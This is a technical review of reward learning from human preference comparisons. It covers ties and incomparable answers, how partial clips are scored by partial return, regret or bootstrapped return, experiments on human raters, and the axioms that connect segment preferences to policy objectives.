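Dropping the ties errs in the other direction, since wins of 50% and 12% give a fitted difference of 1.43. But the size of the error depends on how ties arise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both Rao and Kupper's model and a 1970 alternative by Roger Davidson, in which the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Davidson's model keeps the same ratio of wins to losses as Bradley-Terry, so under his assumptions an engineer could drop every tie and still recover the right difference. An engineer needs to record some ties first to tell which treatment is safe.

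Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they used language models to label them. Their evidence that human data contain many hidden ties is also indirect. They cite earlier work that trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data and found many pairs of replies with an average score difference near zero. In one pair, a user wants to start running and both replies ask what kind of running or programme, which looks like a real tie. In another, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one reply is a list that breaks off in mid-sentence and the other is a complete but repetitive paragraph about homelessness. The average difference is again zero, but a rater could easily see a conflict rather than a tie.

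### Why training produces so many close pairs

Close pairs matter more than their natural frequency suggests, because a common way of choosing questions selects them more often. Engineers train several reward models and ask raters about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method favours segments with similar returns. The logistic curve that turns a difference in return into a predicted preference is steepest at zero, so the same uncertainty about the difference spreads the predictions more for close pairs. If the models' estimates vary by 0.5 either way, their predictions run from 38% to 62% when the true difference is zero, but only from 92% to 97% when it is 3. The argument assumes that the models are equally uncertain about every pair, which is unlikely early in training. Christiano and colleagues also chose questions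 by disagreement and found that it made performance worse on some tasks, though they did not trace this to close pairs.

Mu and colleagues also tested human judgement by acting as the raters themselves. They watched 1.5-second clips and answered 60 questions for each size of reward difference. Their answers matched the simulator's true reward less often as the difference shrank. Some mismatches may reflect different criteria rather than a failure to see the difference, since the written instructions ranked posture, speed and distance in ways that may not match the simulator's reward.

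The training experiments used a program that answered at random when two trajectories had nearly the same return. At the widest margin tested, 30% of the recent average return, 64–76% of the questions chosen by disagreement got a random answer, depending on the task. The proposed method also favours pairs that come from visibly different behaviours, which lowered the range to 52–71%. It learned faster than the other methods tested on most tasks. But the labels in these experiments always name a winner, so it remains unclear how much of the gain could have come from simply adding an option to answer "tie".

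### Preferences with gaps

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, drop the requirement that a rater can compare every pair of trajectories. They keep transitivity and count every trajectory as at least as good as itself, which makes the preference relation a partial preorder.

Indifference in a preorder is transitive, so it cannot represent Luce's ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A is preferred to C. Keeping the preference for A over C requires recording at least one of the tied pairs as incomparable. The same label then covers both differences too small for the rater to notice and real conflicts that prevent a ranking.

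A single utility cannot represent incomparability, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. Incomparability can be represented with several utilities, where one trajectory counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every utility. A and C are incomparable because A scores higher on distance and C scores higher on height. Each utility gives a complete ranking, and the rater's preferences are the comparisons on which all the rankings agree.

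The order dimension is the smallest number of rankings that reproduces the preferences. Drago and colleagues prove that it equals the smallest number of utilities that can represent them. They also show that constructing the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every large collection of trajectories. Under standard assumptions, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently in the worst case. Their fast alternative uses one utility for each trajectory in the largest mutually incomparable set, which can be far more than necessary. If each of a thousand clips has slightly less distance and slightly more height than the one before, the method uses a thousand utilities, although distance and height would be enough.

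The definition of optimality also changes. One policy strictly dominates another if it has higher expected utility under every utility that fits the preferences, and a policy is optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it. Suppose only two policies are available, one that always produces A and one that always produces C. Both are optimal, and the preferences give no reason to choose between them.

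There can be several optimal policies even when the ranking of trajectories is complete. Under a complete ranking, one policy is at least as good as another if, for every n, it is at least as likely to produce one of the n best trajectories. Drago and colleagues compare a policy that splits evenly between the best and middle of three trajectories with one that produces the best 80% of the time and the worst 20%. The second is more likely to produce the best, but the first never produces the worst, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. This condition is quick to check for a complete ranking. When some trajectories are incomparable, it must hold for every complete ranking consistent with the preferences, and the number of those rankings can grow as fast as the factorial of the number of trajectories. Drago and colleagues found no efficient way to check this and suspect that none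 exists.

### A model with an "incomparable" answer

The 2025 theory assumes that the preferences are known and free of error. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds a model of noisy answers with four options: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

They first specify how any such model should behave in extreme cases. As the first trajectory's lead on every objective grows, "first is better" should become the most likely answer, and likewise for the second. If the two are equal on every objective, the most likely answer should be a tie. If each leads on some objective by an equally large margin, the most likely answer should be "incomparable".

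Their own model gives each answer a score h and turns the scores into probabilities. With m objectives, and δ for the list of differences between the two trajectories on each:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}},\qquad h_{\succ}=\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i,\quad h_{\prec}=-\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i,\quad h_{\sim}=\alpha,\quad h_{\parallel}=\gamma\sqrt{m}\;\mathrm{std}(\delta)+\beta$$

The constants α and β set how readily the rater reports ties and incomparability, and γ sets how sensitive the rater is to conflict. The standard deviation measures how unevenly the advantages fall across the objectives. With two objectives, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.57, the model gives these probabilities:

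| Difference in distance and height | First better | Second better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| +4 and −4 | 3% | 3% | 9% | 84% |
| +4 and +4 | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 2% |
| +4 and 0 | 49% | 1% | 18% | 33% |

The differences add up to zero in both of the top rows, so a Bradley-Terry model of the total would predict an even split in each, while the new model predicts different results for the two rows. The bottom row shows a weakness of the new model. A third of the answers are "incomparable" even though the first trajectory is better on distance and no worse on height, because the standard deviation is above zero whenever the advantages are uneven, even if none of them conflict. Drago and colleagues can guarantee that a clear preference is more likely than incomparability when all the differences favor the same trajectory, but only for two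 or three objectives.

Fitting is also harder. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score difference, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss. In the table, the loss for an "incomparable" label is 0.18 at differences of +4 and −4, and the same at −4 and +4, because the order of the trajectories doesn't matter. Halfway between these points, where both differences are zero, the loss is 1.74, but a convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

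Training may therefore stop at a suboptimal solution. The researchers' bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and does not shrink with more data. They have a method that avoids this for two objectives, but the problem is open for three.

Even a perfect fit would not reveal what the objectives are, because the labels do not record them. With two objectives, the data determine each one except for its name and the overall strength of the conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. The sum of the objectives can still be recovered, so a policy that maximises it is safe. The guarantees for other trade-offs weaken with three objectives and largely disappear with more. The model also requires the number of objectives in advance, and it is illustrated in a small grid world rather than with human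 raters.

Finally, the model treats "incomparable" as a sign of conflicting objectives. If it were given the "can't tell" answers from the Pendulum task, it would infer a conflict in every clip where the pendulum had left the screen.

### Whether to force a choice

The best argument for forcing a choice is that the agent will have to act anyway. A robot that cannot both travel further and ride higher has to trade one against the other, even if its rater was undecided. If the pair is left out, a reward model with a single score still ranks A and C, using whatever trade-off the other comparisons imply. If raters lean even slightly one way, forced answers will reveal it over many pairs. An option not to choose also tempts raters to skip hard judgements, which may be why the Atari instructions discouraged its use.

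Against this, Drago and colleagues cite the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that a rational person may have no preference between two options. They also cite several experiments on decision-making, which found that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. In a 2022 study, people who could defer chose more consistently than those who had to choose. That result is weaker than it sounds, because people who can defer will tend to skip the hardest decisions, and their remaining choices would look more consistent even if their judgement were no better. None of the experiments involved robot clips or chatbot replies.

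On balance, the case for allowing "cannot say" is stronger, mainly because engineers can ignore an extra label later but cannot reconstruct one they never collected. They can still collect a forced answer as well. Liu and colleagues derive their result from an imagined procedure in which raters may first declare a tie and must then say which response they would pick. A real interface could do the same for conflicts, with a separate key for clips that the rater could not see or follow. Engineers could also use the follow-up answers to test the assumption that people break ties at random. If most answers favour the longer response or the clip on the left, splitting the ties evenly is the wrong correction.

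## What exactly is compared when the trajectory is partial

A clip begins after something has already happened and ends before the outcome is clear. A rater comparing two clips has to guess, or decide to ignore, what they don't show: how promising the situation was at the start, what the robot will do next, and how its surroundings will respond. Two raters who guess differently can give opposite answers, even if both are careful and neither favours a clip because of which side of the screen it is on.

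The statement "segment A is better than segment B" is incomplete unless it specifies the states in which the segments start, their lengths, what happens after they end, and what the rater believes about the environment. A context c is a particular choice of these four, and A ≻<sub>c</sub> B means that the rater prefers A to B in that context. Preferences may be asymmetric and transitive within each context, but a data set usually records only the two segments and the rater's answer. If A ≻<sub>c</sub> B but B ≻<sub>d</sub> A for another context d, the pooled data contain both preferences without the contexts that explain the reversal.

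### A grid with two possible maps

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Each step has a small penalty and the treasure brings a large reward. One segment shows the robot moving left, with a penalty of 1, and the other has a penalty of 2. A rater prefers the second segment if they think the left edge is a dead end, but prefers the first if they think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

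Suppose the grid is a single row of ten cells with the treasure in cell 10, and the robot starts in cell 2. In the segment "Left" it takes one step to cell 1, and in "Right" it takes two steps to cell 4. If the walls are solid, the robot needs nine more steps after Left and six more after Right, for totals of ten and eight. If the grid wraps around, it needs one more step after Left and four more after Right, because the quickest route from cell 4 is to turn back. The totals are then two and six.

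The two raters want the same thing, and each is consistent. Suppose their choices follow the logistic formula, with the difference in score equal to the number of steps saved. The rater who believes the walls are solid picks Right 88% of the time, and the one who believes in wrapping picks Left 98% of the time. In a data set with equal numbers of both, Left wins 55% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that rate gives the two segments scores only 0.2 apart, even though every rater clearly prefers one of them.

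Swapping the segments' positions on the screen or asking again would not expose the problem, since each rater would mostly repeat the same answer. Telling all the raters whether the grid wraps around would remove the disagreement. That is easy for a toy grid but much harder for a task whose rules the engineers don't fully know.

### Three ways to score a segment

Researchers have proposed several scores that a rater might be using. The most common is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

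$$R(A)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state and a<sub>t</sub> is the robot's action at step t, and the segment ends in state s<sub>T</sub>. This score assumes the rater ignores everything outside the segment.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. It needs two further quantities. V\*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn on average from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the same total if the first action is a. Regret adds up what each action gave away:

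$$\text{regret}(A)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

A segment made up entirely of best actions has a regret of zero, and any other segment has a positive regret. The rater prefers the segment with less. When chance plays no part in the environment, the values of the states in the middle cancel, leaving

$$\text{regret}(A)=V^*(s_0)-\big[R(A)+V^*(s_T)\big]$$

Regret is the value of the starting position minus the reward the robot collected and the reward it can still collect from where the segment ends. A rater who compares segments by regret judges the robot's decisions against the best ones available to it, so the rater must be able to recognise those.

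The bootstrapped return, which Marklund and Van Roy favour, leaves out the starting position and replaces the true value of the final state with the rater's own estimate, V:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(A)=R(A)+V(s_T)$$

The estimate may be wrong, and it may rest on a pessimistic view of how the robot will behave next. A chess player who only wants to win might prefer a segment in which the opponent loses a queen. Under this score, that preference comes from a high V for the resulting board and does not imply that capturing queens is a goal in itself.

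Either of the newer scores can replace the partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret. The table shows all three scores for the row of ten cells, with a reward of −1 per step and 20 for the treasure. With solid walls, cell 1 has a value of 11 (20 minus nine steps), and the value rises by one with each cell to the right. The last column compares two other segments. In "Retreat", the robot steps back from cell 9 to cell 8, and in "Advance", it steps forward from cell 3 to cell 4.

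| Score | Left / Right, solid walls | Left / Right, wrapping grid | Retreat / Advance, solid walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 / −2: Left | −1 / −2: Left | −1 / −1: tie |
| Regret (lower is better) | 2 / 0: Right | 0 / 4: Left | 2 / 0: Advance |
| Bootstrapped return | 10 / 12: Right | 18 / 14: Left | 17 / 13: Retreat |

Unlike the partial return, the two newer scores change with the map. In the last column, all three give different results. The two segments collect the same total reward, so their partial returns tie. The robot that made the right decision does better on regret. The robot that ends nearer to the treasure does better on bootstrapped return, even though it was walking away from the treasure. Each result is reasonable, but the scores measure different things.

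Partial return also depends on the clip's length. If the clip of Right stopped after one step, its partial return would rise from −2 to −1 and tie with Left's. With solid walls, its regret would still be 0 and its bootstrapped return still 12, because a robot on the best route loses nothing if the clip runs longer. A rater who counts only the penalties inside the clip will favour shorter clips in a task like this one, so when segments differ in length, their partial returns partly reflect where the engineer cut the video.

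The three scores give the same preference under fairly strict conditions. If two segments end in the same state, V cancels when their bootstrapped returns are compared, so bootstrapped return and partial return give the same preference. If the segments start in the same state, the environment is deterministic, and the rater's V is correct, then bootstrapped return and regret give the same preference. All three agree when both sets of conditions hold. They also agree if, instead of sharing an end state, both segments finish the task, because no reward remains after either one.

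Comparing two complete answers to the same prompt is close to this last case, which may explain why people who train chatbots rarely discuss the choice of score. But an answer in the middle of a conversation is also a partial trajectory. One reply may be less helpful by itself than another but prompt the user to supply a missing fact, so whether the rater judges it better depends on how they imagine the rest of the conversation.

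When outcomes depend on chance, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. If the win is 11, the gamble earns 0.5 on average and is the better decision. A rater who goes by partial return ranks a won gamble first, the safe action second and a lost gamble last. A rater who goes by regret prefers even a lost gamble to the safe action, because the gamble has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses and the safe action has a regret of 0.5.

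If the win were 9, the gamble would be a bad decision, but the ranking by partial return would be the same. Engineers therefore cannot tell from answers that follow this ranking without error whether the robot should gamble. Knox and colleagues use this example to prove that such answers do not always identify the best policies, however many of them engineers collect. They also prove that a complete, unlimited set of preferences based on regret always identifies them. This is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it does not show that they do.

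### A cycle made from two sensible rules

Each of the three scores assigns one number to each segment. A rater who always uses the same score and holds the same beliefs therefore has asymmetric and transitive preferences, even between segments with different starts or lengths. If the rater switches between scores, the preferences may not have both properties.

In a constructed example with three new segments, A and B start from the same state, which has a value of 10. A earns 5 and ends in a state worth 2, so its regret is 10 − (5 + 2) = 3. B earns 4 and ends in a state worth 5, so its regret is 1. C starts in a different state, worth 8, earns 2 and ends in a state worth 4, so its regret is 2.

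Suppose the rater compares returns when two segments share a start, because the totals are then directly comparable. When the starts differ, the rater thinks it fairer to allow for the robot's opportunities, and compares regrets. The answers are:

- A over B, because they share a start and 5 is more than 4.
- B over C, because the starts differ and a regret of 1 is lower than 2.
- C over A, because the starts differ and a regret of 2 is lower than 3.

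The three answers form a cycle. Partial return alone would rank the segments A, B, C, and regret alone would rank them B, C, A. The rater applied the rule correctly and would give the same answers every time.

The same cycle appears if the question changes from one person to another or from one screen to another. One team might collect pairs with a shared start and ask what the robot gained, while another collects the remaining pairs and asks how well it played. Each team's data would be coherent. An engineer who found the cycle in the merged data would do better to record which question each answer belongs to, and fit a separate score to the answers for each question, than to blame careless raters and discard one of the three answers.

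### Which score people seem to use

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either event ended the episode. The workers learned these rules from instructions and by playing, with rewards described as dollars. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out "can't tell" answers and excluded workers who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

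Because the researchers had taught everyone the reward function, they could calculate both scores for every segment and see which predicted the choices better. On comparisons held back for testing, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for a coin toss. When the difference in partial return was held fixed at 1 or 2 points, workers still tended to choose the segment in which the van's position had improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

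The second result is more informative because it shows directly that people considered something other than the rewards in the clip. The losses favour regret only slightly. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 57% for the workers' actual choices, compared with 54% for partial return. Both models leave much of the workers' behaviour unexplained. The grid was also deterministic, so the study could not show whether people care about good decisions or about good outcomes that include the van's final position.

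When the researchers divided the preferences into small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 each, rewards fitted with regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with partial return. With a tenth of the data or more, both did so every time. The comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced policies that were worse than random driving.

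### Whether raters need to know the best behaviour

Regret compares each action with the best one available, but raters may not know which action is best. Marklund and Van Roy point out that people often want an AI system because they cannot make effective decisions themselves. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) similarly object in *SP3O* that a person who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate how far a segment falls short of it.

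Knox and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and note that many methods that learn from demonstrations make a similar one, that people behave almost optimally. Their experiment also partly addresses the objection to it. They designed the delivery grid so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out from most positions. The workers must sometimes have misjudged the regret of a segment, but regret still predicted their choices better than partial return did, so a rough sense of which segment wasted more seems to be enough.

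This reply is convincing only for people who know the rules but cannot calculate the best route. The treasure example applies to people who have the rules wrong, whom the comprehension test was meant to remove. If a rater wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, stepping left from the edge looks like the best possible action. On the true map, the robot would only bump into a wall. A program that fits regret using that map can therefore account for the rater's choices only by inferring a large reward for moving left there, which trains the robot to push against the wall.

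The model in *SP3O* asks less of the rater, who estimates how well the policy on the screen will do from here on and does not have to imagine the best one. For a segment of L steps, the score is

$$S(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k)\;+\;\gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q̂ is the rater's estimate of what the current policy will earn from the last state and action onwards, and may be wrong by up to some amount ν. Assmus and colleagues place this model between partial return and regret. It counts the future, as regret does, but requires knowledge only of how the environment responds to the current policy. (Their printed formula for the regret model has the wrong sign and would favour the segment with more regret.)

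A clip's value can depend heavily on the continuation the rater assumes. In the row of ten cells with solid walls, Right has a bootstrapped return of 12 if the robot then heads straight for the treasure. If the rater has noticed that this robot always turns back at cell 5 and wanders for the 30 steps left in the episode, the same clip is worth −32 without discounting. A rater who has seen the robot many times could therefore disagree about many clips with a new colleague who expects sensible behaviour.

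The formula also shows what depends on the length of a segment. The longer the clip, the less the score relies on the rater's guess about the future, because γ<sup>L−1</sup> shrinks. With γ at 0.99, the guess keeps 96% of its weight for a clip of 5 steps and 61% for one of 50. But longer clips mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating a policy's value from segments that combines both effects:

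$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;\gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

N is the total number of steps the raters can watch, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. As L grows, the first term rises and the second falls, so the best length balances the two, and it increases with N. Experiments with a simulated running robot showed this pattern across lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six values of N.

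In those experiments, a program generated the preferences instead of people. It calculated them from the true reward, used the recorded remainder of each run as its estimate of the future, and cast 50 votes on every pair. The results support the algorithm when the model is right, but they don't show whether human raters forecast a policy's behaviour at all, or how accurately they could.

### Separating what people want from what they believe

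Using the bootstrapped return is another way to deal with mistaken raters. Engineers fit the reward r and the value estimate V together, then train the policy on r alone. If a rater believes that the grid wraps around, that belief raises V at the left edge, but r still rewards reaching the treasure. A robot with the correct map can then take the correct route to it. Marklund and Van Roy give general conditions for this in their Alignment Theorem.

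The researchers illustrate this with two simulated raters on a five-by-five grid. Both want the robot in the top right corner, but one believes that the walls are solid and the other that the grid wraps around. Each compares short random walks by their bootstrapped return, with logistic noise. The raters made different choices, yet the researchers recovered the same reward from each set. It took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 cells, but the method could not generalise from one cell to another.

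Learning slows as the differences in V grow, because the rater's expectations obscure the rewards in the clip. Showing only pairs that end in the same state speeds up learning, since the two values then cancel. Engineers can arrange this in a simulator, but two clips of a real robot will rarely end in exactly the same position. The researchers also fitted each rater's choices separately. Pooled choices would need a separate V for each belief, so engineers would have to know or infer which raters hold which beliefs.

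### When engineers assume the wrong score

The rater's score and the one in the engineer's formula may differ. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether the learned reward would still match the rater's goals, given unlimited data and, where the rater uses regret, an accurate map of the environment for the program:

| Rater actually uses | Engineer assumes partial return | Engineer assumes regret | Engineer assumes bootstrapped return |
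|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, because it equals the partial return when V is zero everywhere. But it does not correct for mistaken beliefs if the rater judges by regret. The human evidence so far favours regret over partial return without ruling out the bootstrapped return, so nobody can say with confidence which row applies.

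In one of the failures, the learned reward depends on which clips the engineer happened to show. Suppose two actions from the same state earn rewards of 0 and 0.5, but in the clips the first leads to a state that the rater values at 1 and the second to a state that the rater values at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater usually prefers the first clip. If such pairs are common enough in the data, an engineer who assumes partial return will infer a higher reward for the first action, even though it earns less. Other pairs could produce the correct order.

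In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine the combination they consider most common, in which people judge by regret and engineers assume partial return. The engineers then learn an approximation of each step's optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), rather than its reward. This advantage is the negative of the step's regret. In the row of cells with solid walls, a step towards the treasure has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2.

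If the approximation is exact, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so a policy that maximises the total advantage will always take the best action. Training can even be faster, because each advantage already reflects the action's long-term consequences.

Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, but that constant can make the robot behave badly. Adding 1.5, for example, makes a step towards the treasure worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5, so the robot gains 1 from every round trip between two cells and does best by pacing back and forth forever. Subtracting a constant instead makes the robot end every episode as soon as it can, which is harmful in tasks where it should keep going.

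Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned numbers as rewards with choosing the action that has the highest number. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. In 73 of those 75, whether the robot could gain by going in circles correctly predicted which approach did better. Part of the remedy is to let clips continue after an episode ends, with zero reward for each extra step. This moved the best action's number in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. A program that followed regret generated all the preferences in this study.

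These results may help explain why partial return has worked well in practice despite describing people's preferences poorly. Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to chatbots. Engineers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply and ignore the later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for later turns. That depends on raters having thought about the later turns when they compared the replies.

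### Telling raters which question to answer

Engineers can try to change how raters answer instead of changing the formula to suit them. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what was visible in the clip, in effect asking them to compare partial returns. This may not have fully worked. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the rewards learned in that project included future rewards, which suggests that the contractors looked ahead anyway.

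*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of influence in the delivery game. The researchers displayed each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to elicit partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" regret. The table shows whether the answers fitted the intended score better than a control group's answers.

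| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown on screen | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No difference |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

Showing the score is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that engineers are trying to learn. The other interventions are usable in practice, but the evidence for them is weaker than the p-values indicate, because the tests treat several hundred judgements from nine or ten people as independent.

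Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people trained to calculate regret were too tired to apply it to a new game, and they did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement. In the new game, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. This fits the 2022 finding and suggests that people naturally use regret when nobody asks them to calculate it.

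Training people to answer according to a score does not guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to use partial return in the original game followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to good driving less often than the rewards learned from the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to the same weakness as before, that comparisons by partial return do not determine the level of the reward.

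A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that good decisions could have bad outcomes. Here the question about decision-making had no significant effect. A third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people weigh the rewards in the clip together with the van's final position. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards regret. Small changes in wording can therefore alter which comparison people make, in ways that study designers cannot yet reliably predict.

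## From preferences over segments to an objective for a policy

Suppose a rater gives one answer for every pair of segments, and all the answers fit a single ranking. In the terms used by Christiano and colleagues, a reward function generates these preferences if the rater always prefers the segment with the higher sum of rewards, and the agent should then collect a high total reward. That conclusion needs three further assumptions. The first is that preferences between clips of a second or two extend to the much longer periods over which the policy will act. The second is that comparisons of things that have already happened can guide the choice of a policy, which only makes some trajectories more likely than others. The third is that comparisons of whole clips can be turned into the number that training needs for every step.

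### From segments to futures

Marklund and Van Roy, who favour the bootstrapped return (partial return plus the rater's estimate V of the final state), distinguish preferences between segments from preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over infinitely long trajectories. Running a policy in an environment produces a lottery, so training a policy requires preferences between lotteries. But nobody can watch even one infinite trajectory, so engineers have to infer these preferences from preferences between segments, using two axioms that connect them.

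The axiom of reward representation states that some reward function r accounts for the rater's preferences between lotteries. Infinite trajectories can have infinite totals, so Marklund and Van Roy compare discounted totals and let the discount factor γ approach 1:

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma\uparrow 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right)\ge 0$$

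In effect, the lottery with the higher average reward per step is preferred. If the averages are equal, the preferred lottery is the one that accumulates more reward before settling to that average.

The axiom of alignment concerns what the rater imagines after a segment ends. It requires that some policy and some rules for the environment, possibly mistaken, describe this imagined future. The rater must then prefer segment A to segment B exactly when they would prefer the lottery that starts with A and continues under that policy and those rules to the lottery that starts with B and continues in the same way.

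By the Alignment Theorem, if both axioms hold, some pair (r, V) reproduces the rater's choices between segments through the bootstrapped return. In any such pair, r also gives the rater's preferences between lotteries, so engineers can discard V after fitting the pair.

The row of ten cells from the previous section illustrates the proof. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the treasure and 0 for any other step. Every trajectory that reaches the treasure and stays there has an infinite total, so the totals are the same for Left and Right. The proof therefore subtracts the long-run average reward the rater expects, which is 1 per step here. A step at the treasure now counts as 0 and any other step as −1. If the walls are solid, Left takes one step and ends nine steps from the treasure, for a total of −10. Right takes two steps and ends six away, for a total of −8.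 The part of each total from inside the clip is the partial return. The rest depends only on the clip's final state, so it can serve as V. If the rater thinks the grid wraps around, the totals become −2 for Left and −6 for Right, because V changes while r stays the same.

Beliefs about the future can also change the average. A rater who expects the robot to spend only half its time at the treasure subtracts 0.5 instead of 1, which raises every reward by 0.5. This doesn't change any preference between infinite trajectories, because it shifts them all equally. In a task that can end, the same is true only if engineers keep counting rewards after the end.

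We still have to rule out a second pair that fits the same answers with a different r. Take segments that end in the same state, so that V cancels, and rescale both candidate rewards to give the best step 1 and the worst step 0. Suppose a third step gets 0.7 under the first candidate and 0.3 under the second. Compare a long segment that repeats this step with an equally long one that spends half its time on the best step and half on the worst. The mixed segment averages 0.5 per step under both candidates, so the repeated step has a higher total under the first candidate and a lower total under the second, and the two cannot both fit the rater's answers.

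This argument requires the rater to make difficult comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy count any sequence of states and actions as a segment, even one in which the robot jumps between distant places, which no camera could record. The segments needed to tell the two candidates apart also get longer as the candidates get closer.

The theorem also requires that, in the future the rater imagines, the share of time the robot eventually spends in each state does not depend on where the segment ended. Otherwise there is no single average to subtract. Suppose a robot falls down the stairs at the end of a segment, and the rater expects it to stay broken forever and receive no further reward, while an intact robot would keep receiving 0.5 per step. By the first axiom, the rater prefers any segment that leaves the robot intact, however much the robot achieved before falling in the other segment. No finite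 V for the broken state can reproduce this preference for segments of every length, because enough good steps before the fall would outweigh it. If the segments are short, a low enough V might still fit the rater's answers, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward fitted alongside it is right. This is a serious gap because permanent damage is often what people most want a robot to avoid.

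A rater who ignores everything after the clip appears to violate the second axiom too. Suppose each action in state 1 has a reward of 1 and each action in state 2 has a reward of -1. A clip that acts once in state 1 and ends in state 2 has a partial return of 1, while a clip that shows only state 1 before any action has a partial return of 0. The rater therefore prefers the longer clip, but no imagined future can justify this, because the longer clip is the shorter one followed by the worst possible move. Marklund and Van Roy solve the problem by adding a fictitious state with zero reward, which the robot enters when the clip ends, so that the rater counts as someone who imagines zero reward afterwards.

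The argument still relies heavily on the first axiom, that a reward accounts for the rater's preferences between lotteries. Marklund and Van Roy assume this axiom and mention that more basic conditions could imply it.

### From trajectories to chances of trajectories

A ranking of whole trajectories, like the earlier ranking of segments A, B and C, does not determine whether getting the middle one for certain is better than a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose a delivery robot can deliver a parcel quickly, deliver it slowly or drop it, and the rater prefers these trajectories in that order. If quick delivery scores 1 and a dropped parcel scores 0, an even gamble between them has an expected score of 0.5. The gamble is then better than slow delivery if slow delivery scores 0.3, and worse if it scores 0.7, although both scores fit the rater's ranking.

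In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which preferences between lotteries fix such a score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes their theorem as the formal basis for maximising expected utility. Two of its four conditions are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries instead of segments. With A, B and C standing for lotteries, the other two are:

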